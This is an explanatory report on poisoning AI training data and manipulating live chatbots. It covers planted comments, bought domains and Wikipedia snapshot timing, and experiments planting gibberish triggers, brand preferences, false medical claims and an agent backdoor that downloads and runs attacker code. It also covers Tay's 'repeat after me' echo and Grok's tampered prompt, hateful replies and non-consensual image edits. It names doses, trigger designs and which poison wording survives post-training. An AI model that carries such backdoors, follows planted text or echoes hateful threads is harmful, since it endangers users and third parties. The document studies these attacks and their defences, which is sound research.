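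The first factor is probably too high, because it counts pages with a comment system even if a stranger can't simply post there. In a separate, larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them from people without an account. If only those pages were open to an attacker, the inclusion rate would drop to about 0.03% and the 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. An attacker can register accounts, so the true figure may lie in between. But the estimate also leaves out server-side spam protection, which the researchers could not see in saved pages, and moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

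The filters' low pass rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because they would have rejected nearly all the same pages without the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Many of the rejected pages presumably failed the language filter because they weren't in English. When the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, the pass rate did not rise significantly. A comment's chances of getting through seem to depend mainly on the page around it, so an attacker gains little by polishing the comment, but the filters also hardly check it.

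Graf and colleagues compare their figure of 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. This assumes that somebody tries to comment on every page in the crawl. The comparison also counts documents rather than words, and a comment of a few dozen words adds much less training text than an encyclopedia article.

The larger uncertainty is whether commercial pipelines resemble this open one. The big AI companies may revisit sites more often or strip out comments, so the 0.13% could be too high or too low for them. The experiment was also a simulation on saved pages, apart from some comments posted to a private test site to check that they would appear in the extracted text. Developers who publish their methods are easier to study, but attackers can also test planted text against their real filters. Groups building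 models for less common languages may be at greater risk because there is less genuine text to outweigh what an attacker adds.

### Stopping planted text before training

Integrity checks are the natural defense against bought domains. The dataset's maker computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and publishes it alongside the address. The download program computes the fingerprint again and discards any file that doesn't match. The makers of six of the datasets began publishing fingerprints after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. According to its PyPI page, img2dataset can download images from 100 million addresses in 20 hours on a single machine, so checking the pictures by eye is impractical.

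The check works, but it discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC-3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would save most of those images, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them. The makers of LAION-400M kept the fingerprints optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The paper's reviewers complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had come out without fingerprints since they first posted the paper.

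The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now publishes file fingerprints with its newer exports, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Users can check these to confirm that a download is complete and unaltered, but they do little about a snapshot taken before a vandal's edit was removed, because the fingerprints still match.

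Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing to address that problem. The first was to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). The second was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. They estimated that lengthening the review time from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop a subtle falsehood that no editor notices, and rarely edited articles would remain more exposed than frequently edited ones.

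Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but it seems to have made its later changes for other reasons. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker. This halves the number of opportunities for the attack. The newer exports draw on a separate data store, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) presents them as a way to guarantee a more dependable service. It is unclear whether an outsider can still predict when an edit will enter them. The old system also still produces a file of current articles that a number of tools rely on.

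A score for how likely volunteers are to undo an edit helps more directly with filtering. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, added one to its Wikidata feeds in April 2026. Customers could use it to hold back doubtful entries if they choose to check it.

Planted comments need a different defence because there is no trusted original to compare them with. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs separate comments from the main text and either drop them or filter them separately. This would fix the weakness their experiment exposed, in which a bad comment passes the quality filter because the article it is attached to is good. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so a program that recognised its usual layouts might be able to separate many of them. Dropping every comment would be simpler but would also remove useful ones, such as corrections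 to the article and first-hand answers to readers' questions. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one visitor can post and removing repetitive messages.

Developers can also use a program to compare two successive crawls of the same page and mark any comment that is new in the second. Most new comments are genuine, so deleting them all would be excessive. The marks are more useful for choosing which comments to review, especially when similar wording appears on many unrelated sites at about the same time. Graf and colleagues proposed this comparison but did not test how many planted comments it would catch or how many genuine ones it would flag.

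Blocklists work best where a whole website is the problem. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, used one to exclude the Pravda network of propaganda sites. But somebody has to identify the sites first, and a blocklist doesn't help with a planted comment on a respectable newspaper's page or a trusted domain that has changed owners unnoticed. Carlini and colleagues mention the opposite approach of accepting an item only if it appears on many websites. That would hinder a lone attacker, but a network of sites that copy one another could easily pass the test, and an accurate page about an obscure subject might fail it.

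## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Planted text that gets past the filters is still a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of that data, which made larger models look safer. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to plant more.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

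### The 250-document experiment

The researchers, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models of four sizes from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

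A poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | preceding text)),

which is low for fluent text and high for improbable text. At a perplexity of 100, the typical token had a probability of about 1%. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

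The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. That was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. The backdoor also started working at a similar point in training, after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

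One reason dilution had so little effect may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The clean text also never contains the trigger, so the model presumably doesn't learn any other response to the trigger from it.

The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers tested it by continuing the pretraining of a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned text. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text. If so, scattering poisoned documents across the web would not weaken an attack.

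Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One formula that fits their results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the number of examples in the fine-tuning set and b is the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate constant, b only has to grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds ln(5/3) / −ln(0.86), or about 3.4, to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, but the measured success rates themselves barely changed with the amount of clean data.

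### Why a fixed number matters, and where the evidence stops

The experiment needed 250 planted documents to change the 13-billion-parameter model. An earlier study used 0.1% of the training text, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number needed stays constant, an attacker's job gets easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to plant the same few documents.

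That condition matters because the largest models in public use have far more than 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues trained no models above that size. They argue that larger models will be increasingly susceptible, and they cite other work in which larger models learned more readily from poisoned data.

The researchers are more cautious about worse behaviours. They chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure during pretraining, and they leave open whether a more complex backdoor would need more examples. They also did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In their ethics statement, they say the work falls short of a successful end-to-end attack, one in which the backdoor lasts from the planted text to a finished assistant.

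### What survives post-training

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models on good example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. One of four kinds of poison made up 0.1% of each model's pretraining text, or 100 million tokens.

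The gibberish backdoor persisted almost unchanged through post-training, and up to 100% of the answers to prompts containing the trigger were nonsense. A second backdoor made a model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. After post-training, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of that text than clean models did under a hand-written attack.

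The third kind of poison had no trigger. It promoted one product over a rival, or a false fact over a true one, in 50 comparisons of each type. On questions the researchers had kept out of the training text, the finished models still favored the planted answers more often than clean models did.

The fourth attack was a jailbreak, meant to make the model answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Post-training stopped the attack from working. A safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers, though the trigger often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such complicated behaviour, so the attack might work on stronger ones.

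An attack counts as "persistent" here if the poisoned model still differs measurably from a clean one after post-training, even if most of the effect is gone. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest persistent dose only with their strongest attack, gibberish. That attack clearly persisted when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training text, or 1 million tokens, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

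Their models also trained on only 5% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens in a full training run of OLMo, the open model family whose recipe they copied. A full run gives the 7-billion-parameter model nearly 300 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues never went above about 40 when they trained from scratch. Neither study tested whether a few hundred planted documents still work when a model of the same size trains for that much longer.

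### A preference that fades and a command that stays

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict. In the brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, described in the first section, a 0.1% poison rate shifted the largest model's brand preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that shift remained after post-training. That model had 1.3 billion parameters.

The smaller models in the same experiment kept more of the preference after post-training. A 65-million-parameter model moved by 18.6 points before post-training and 7.4 points after, so it retained about 40% of the effect, compared with 14% for the largest model. The amount of planted text made surprisingly little difference. With a hundredth as much, the largest model still moved by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 points after. Graf and colleagues scored each pair of companies on 20 held-out comparisons,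 so gaps of two or three points may be little more than noise.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a far more durable effect. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent, a system that can take actions, in this case by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training used clean data and combined example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

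The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes after the model's release.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a particular company's name in a file path, which an employee might type on their own. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

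| Trigger | Counting rule | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | At least one harmful command in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Company name in a file path | Each single try | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | At least one harmful command in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare characters | Each single try | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

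To get the most striking figures, 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, the researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. They reason that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is a reasonable way to measure the attacker's chances, but the risk from any single request is lower.

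The two counting rules together also show that the risk was uneven. If every request to the middle model had carried the same 10.9% risk, the chance of at least one harmful command in 32 tries would have been

1 − (1 − 0.109)^32 ≈ 97.5%.

The actual figure was 51.9%, so the harmful commands were concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs. The three runs for that model used the same recipe, but their results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. The increase from the smallest model to the largest is clear for the company-name trigger, but three model sizes and such variable runs are weak evidence for what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

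Part of the gap between the triggers may come from the test requests. The researchers tested the company name in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is natural. They tested the rare characters in unrelated tasks, after removing any that involved downloading or installing. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the harmful command, but those tests used general command-line tasks, so they don't show how an agent would respond to a set-up request that named another company.

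### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast with the brand preference comes from what the two studies measured. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made sentences, whereas the agent study counted commands that the model wrote and allowed 32 attempts. But even on a single try, the largest agent issued the harmful command half the time when the company name was present. The rare characters worked on only 1.8% of single tries, so the contrast with the fading brand preference holds only for the company name.

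A preference may also be harder to keep in place than a triggered rule, because more genuine text competes with it. The web contains plenty of text about Citroën and Renault, one of the brand pairs Graf and colleagues used, but hardly any that would compete with a rule about a phrase that appears nowhere else. This explanation is plausible, but the earlier persistence study doesn't fit it well. In that study, the jailbreak had a trigger and disappeared, while the product preferences had no trigger and left a measurable trace.

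The evidence on the wording of the poison is better, because the agent study directly compared two kinds of planted text. "Demonstrations" were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the harmful command. "Declarations" stated the rule as a fact in ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals and forum answers. With the company-name trigger and 32 tries, declarations led the largest agent to issue the command for 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare-character trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

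Graf and colleagues used only question-and-answer texts, which are much closer to demonstrations. On this reading, the two studies agree better than their headline numbers suggest, because imitation conversations had little lasting effect in either. Changing the labels on the brand texts did not make the effect last. Before post-training, the largest model moved by 18 to 19 points whether the texts looked like a chatbot transcript, used "Q" and "A", or had no labels. After post-training, the shifts were 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points, respectively.

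The declarations were also far more varied. The researchers generated them from 20 technical fields, 500 topics per field and 50 document styles, which allows 500,000 combinations. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 short texts for each pair of brands and planted 40 of them. Each planted text must have appeared roughly 20,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's training set. A model could learn a lot about those 40 texts without forming a robust preference, although before post-training it did apply the preference to questions it had not seen.

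Finally, the two experiments used different post-training. Before post-training, the largest agent model issued the harmful command for 30.2% of requests with the company-name trigger, counted over 32 tries. After the first stage, it did so for 92.0%. That stage taught the model to answer requests with commands, which made it more likely to produce the harmful one. The brand study's post-training used general chat and safety examples, which did not particularly call for opinions about car makers.

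The most useful next comparison would be to plant a brand preference through varied documents that state it as a fact, which neither study did. If the preference survived, that would mean the wording matters more than the type of behaviour. That outcome would also be more worrying for the public, because an article that praises a product contains nothing unusual for a filter to detect.

### The same dose in tokens

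Percentages make it hard to see that several of these experiments used similar amounts of planted text. Multiplying the poison rate by the size of the training set gives

0.00016% × 260 billion ≈ 420,000 tokens

for the 250-document result, and

0.0005% × 100 billion = 500,000 tokens

for the smallest dose that had any effect in the agent study.

| Experiment | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Result |
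|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 420,000 | Reliable gibberish after the trigger, tested before post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4 billion | 0.0005% | 500,000 | Harmful command for 1.4% of requests in 32 tries, rare trigger, after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | 0.001% | About 520,000 | Preference up 11.2 points before post-training, 2.3 after |
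| Zhang and colleagues, 604 million to 7 billion | 0.001% | 1 million | Gibberish that survives post-training |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4 billion | 0.1% | 100 million | Harmful command for 92.7% of requests in 32 tries, company-name trigger, after post-training |

About half a million tokens of planted text reliably produced gibberish in one experiment but had a barely detectable effect in another. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run, and the attack succeeded slightly less often (0.8%) on a model trained with 20 times as many poisoned documents. The model trained with fewer poisoned documents produced the harmful command in 0.07% of single tries.

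The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour. When the agent researchers planted 250 documents, the harmful command never appeared after post-training at any of the three model sizes. Their documents were much shorter, though, at about 200 tokens each, so all 250 held only about 50,000 tokens.

Length also matters for the comment-section attack. The previous section's estimate of about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into a training set treats each comment as equal to one of the long documents that Souly and colleagues used. A planted comment of 37.5 words has around 50 tokens. If the total amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need more than 30 times as many comments. None of these studies varied only the length of the poisoned documents, so it isn't clear which matters more.

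### False medical claims

Earlier work had asked whether planted text could make a model produce gibberish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) asked whether planted falsehoods could make it give dangerous medical advice. The study came from the team of Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the New York hospital system NYU Langone.

The researchers made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training text. They gave the model adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out bad answers, and measured how often it completed them with harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions. The increase is modest and gives little indication of how often a patient with an ordinary question would get bad advice.

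The poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, which may be the more important finding. These benchmarks cover many subjects, so wrong answers about a few treatments would lower a model's score very little. A hospital that compared two models by their benchmark scores would have no reason to prefer the clean one.

Some medical subjects are probably easier targets than others. In the study's supplement, which has counts of medical terms in The Pile, an open training collection, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Most of the medical terms are in text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, where an outsider can't simply post a comment. A small amount of false text on the open web about a rarely mentioned drug would have less genuine text to compete with.

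Alber and colleagues also built a screen for the model's answers. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A claim with no matching link is suspect. According to the review, the screen had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful answers, and an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful:

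F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These two figures give a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The screen works without anyone knowing how a falsehood entered the model, so it is useful against ordinary errors as well as poisoning. But it needs a complete and current database, and few subjects have one as good as medicine's.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

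A developer who suspects poisoning after training will find it difficult to locate. Ordinary capability tests don't help detect backdoors or false medical claims. In the agent study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Poisoned and clean Pythia models scored within about a percentage point of each other on every test Souly and colleagues ran.

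Right after poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes responded to phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester could have set off the backdoor by accident. After further pretraining on clean text, they responded only to the trigger itself. Poison introduced early in training may therefore be harder to discover than poison introduced at the end.

Souly and colleagues list several older defences. Some look for strange strings in a user's input, or alter the input slightly to try to break the trigger. These might catch a run of rare characters, but normal text also contains many odd strings, and a file path with a company's name in it is not odd. The agent also needs the exact path to do its job, so altering it would break legitimate requests.

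Other methods examine the model itself. Developers can try to reconstruct likely triggers from suspicious internal activity, or train a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones. They can also remove suspicious parts of the network and retrain the rest.

More training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as it gradually did with the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. The speed varied between runs, and the researchers could not explain why. Targeted training worked much faster. Souly and colleagues planted the switch to German in copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. After 100 examples, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. The same kind of training brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia close to zero.

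But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted could not write them. General post-training is a fairer test because developers would do it anyway, and its results are mixed. It removed the jailbreak in the study by Zhang and colleagues and most of the brand preference, but left the gibberish and the company-name backdoor almost intact. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, although those backdoors were planted after pretraining.

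*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends monitoring an agent's actions instead of searching for the backdoor's trigger, because the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever the trigger is. A developer can run commands in an isolated environment, allow only certain operations, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or have a classifier check each command first. The researchers did not test these measures against their own backdoor. The measures also would not help much against a slanted product recommendation, which a model can give without issuing a command.

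Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in models they had trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. None of these papers reports a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning the pretraining text of a deployed frontier model. An attack could go unnoticed if the poisoned model still passed its benchmarks, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

Zhang and colleagues propose that big developers could study poisoning without waiting for an attack, by planting harmless backdoors in their own training text at several doses and checking which ones remain in the finished model. This would test the effect at full scale, with the real filters and post-training, and would give people who build detection tools known backdoors to look for.

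## Chatbots that post on social networks: Tay and Grok

A chatbot with its own account on a social network can read a stranger's post and reply publicly within seconds, without the post first going through a crawl, a quality filter or a round of training. The evidence that Microsoft's Tay learned its racism from Twitter is surprisingly weak, although people usually attribute the failures of such chatbots to learning from internet users and cite Tay as the standard example.

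### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to talk like a teenage American girl, on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on the morning of 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians, and they expected it to pick up more language from its conversations. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*.

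Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, compiled the most detailed timeline from threads on /pol/, the 4chan board whose posts were later used to train GPT-4chan. His blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), gives clock times without a time zone, so readers can tell the order of events and the time between them, but not how long after Tay's launch each one happened.

The first /pol/ thread about Tay started at 11:00. For nearly six hours, posters tried to provoke the bot more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that they knew how it worked or had corrupted it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever text followed the phrase "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with an example showing that it worked. IEEE Spectrum describes a more direct appeal, a 4chan post a few hours after the launch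 that linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute. Its team included editorial staff, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), but nobody could have checked tweets at that rate before they were posted. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst ones. Accounts differ on whether Tay was shut down on Wednesday evening or Thursday, perhaps only because of time zones.

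Microsoft's explanation changed slightly over the next two days. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He also described a coordinated attack by some people, but added that they had exploited a vulnerability and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" in not preparing for such an attack.

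A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Then, without any attack, it got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Because the tweets mentioned Tay's own account, they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

### Echoed and unprompted tweets

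Tay produced offensive tweets in at least three ways: it repeated users' words on request, it agreed with something hateful when a user led it to, and it answered ordinary questions offensively by itself. CNNMoney reported the first two.

The echoed tweets seem to have been the largest group, especially among the worst. Security specialist Davi Ottenheimer noticed the pattern on the day. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he writes that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". The Verge searched the 96,000 tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to copying, and The Guardian thought Tay was in most cases only repeating other people's statements.

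None of them published a count. Ottenheimer doesn't explain how he classified the tweets, and he describes the sample he posted as small and non-random. Screenshots are even weaker evidence, because people who dictated a tweet often cropped out their own half of the exchange to make it look spontaneous. The worst tweets have been deleted, so outsiders can no longer determine what proportion were dictated.

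Some of Tay's offensive tweets clearly did not just repeat what users had written. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It also said the Holocaust was made up when asked whether it had happened. The Washington Post found that Tay had also given two incompatible opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, the transgender former athlete.

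Thomas considered the Gervais reply less foul than the dictated tweets and typical of a program that stitches together phrases from a large collection of text. That seems right about the Gervais reply, but the Holocaust reply is as bad as many of the dictated tweets. The phrase "It was made up" would fit thousands of harmless questions, so it may not reflect anything Tay had learned about the Holocaust.

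### Did Tay learn racism?

One reason to think Tay learned from users is that Microsoft had advertised a bot that would improve through conversation. CNNMoney adds that Microsoft had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data used to build Tay, but apparently did not filter what it picked up afterwards. IEEE Spectrum goes further, stating that Tay internalised some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gives the Gervais tweet as an example.

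Tay's connection of Hitler with atheism is a weak example of manipulation because nobody has shown that a troll taught it. Tay was built from public data, which contains plenty of arguments about both, so it could have picked up the connection before its launch.

Better evidence would be Tay using a phrase it got from one user in replies to others who hadn't asked for it. Thomas originally claimed that this was happening, and that echoed text went into Tay's language system for reuse. Later the same day he searched for examples, found none and withdrew the claim. Tay also contradicted itself, tweeting that it hated feminists and, at another point, "i love feminism now". This suggests that it hadn't been converted to any view.

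The echo function explains far more of the known tweets, though its origin is uncertain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced it to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that follows hand-written rules. One version of ALICE had rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But when he tried a live copy, "repeat this" produced an echo and "repeat after me" produced only three dots. The resemblance suggests a link, but an echo command is simple enough that Microsoft's programmers could have written their own.

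Thomas concluded that the root cause was poor testing, since a developer had left in a feature that somebody should have found and removed before launch. He had no access to Tay's code and says he may be wrong. A commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version told him that Tay was a kind of search engine, which nobody has verified. Even if it was, Tay could still have learned from users, because a program that picks replies from a stored collection can be corrupted if users' messages are added to the collection.

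Microsoft could have settled most of this but never did. It did not identify the vulnerability, as The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) noted. It also did not disclose whether the echo function was deliberate, whether one person's messages could change what Tay told others within those 16 hours, how many tweets were offensive, or how many accounts took part in the "coordinated attack". Lee mentioned stress tests and filters but did not give their results.

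On this evidence, "trolls taught Tay to be racist" is mostly wrong about the mechanism. Trolls dictated many of the worst tweets, and the source of the rest is unknown. Persistent abuse can corrupt a bot that does learn from its users. Thomas cites a developer whose own chatbot turned racist within a day or two, apparently because of one particularly vitriolic person, and was still making occasional racist remarks months later. (Many newer assistants learn from users through ratings, which the next section covers.)

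### What goes into a Grok reply

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It has an account on X (formerly Twitter), and anyone who mentions that account under a post can get a public reply. The software combines the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the post and its surrounding thread, the user's request, and perhaps search results from X. The model writes a reply based on this text, and the account publishes it.

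The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so a strange reply can come from changed instructions, posts the system has just read, the model's training, or the user's request. These causes can look identical in a screenshot. Grok's answers also become posts in the thread, which the system may read before answering again.

### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about unrelated topics, such as baseball. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and, according to xAI, violated its policies and bypassed its normal review of prompt changes. The company did not name the person.

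This explanation fits the evidence well. If Grok had been imitating the posts it read, its replies would have mentioned South Africa mainly under posts about South Africa. A new version of the model could also have produced the off-topic replies, but that would do little to explain why they started suddenly and stopped once xAI corrected the prompt.

The May incident is the clearest of the four cases considered here because it required no outside attack. Someone with access to Grok's instructions changed what it told everyone, without planting anything online. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

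### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that it said had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. After removing individual lines and comparing the results, xAI identified three as responsible. They were instructions to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

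xAI's account gives live context a real part in the failure. The company said that the instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. If a user wrote something antisemitic and then asked Grok for its opinion, Grok had an instruction to match the mood. Its agreement would then be visible to the next user, who could push a little further. The posts supplied much of the hatred, but ordinary posts on X have always included some hatred, and it was the company's software that told Grok to go along with it.

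xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. In one sense that is probably true, since nobody had to retrain the model to start or stop the behaviour. But the three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler. A model that turns "be engaging" into praise for Hitler must have learned the relevant language in training, and its post-training evidently did not stop it from using that language. The fair comparison would be to give the same instructions and threads to several other models, and xAI published nothing of the kind. It didn't publish the results of its line-by-line tests either, so outsiders have to take its word for which lines mattered.

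The explanation may also be incomplete. By xAI's account, the faulty update went live late on 7 July, but Grok had already drawn criticism on 6 July for replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood. Around the same time, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July. The old instructions in the faulty update probably made the problem much worse, but it had begun before they took effect.

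Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Some users did set out to provoke it, but a company chooses that kind of compliance, or fails to prevent it, when it writes the instructions and trains the model.

### Undressing people in public

In the third Grok episode, which dates back to at least May 2025, users got Grok to replace women's clothes in pictures with bikinis or lingerie. Just before Christmas, X added an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform, according to *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, an AFP report on Antena 3. By the end of December, large numbers of people were using Grok to create sexualised images of real people, mostly women and girls, without their consent.

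The public reply function made this worse. Someone who saw a stranger's photo on X could ask for an altered version by replying to the post, without downloading the photo or finding a specialist website. Grok then published the result underneath, where the person in the photo and her followers could see it. Onlookers could also see from each reply that the request worked and how to phrase their own, so the practice could spread without anyone organising it.

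Here the photo is the live context, and users did not need to plant text or change the model. They asked for something harmful, and the system produced it. This is misuse rather than poisoning, although the people harmed were third parties, as they are when somebody poisons a source.

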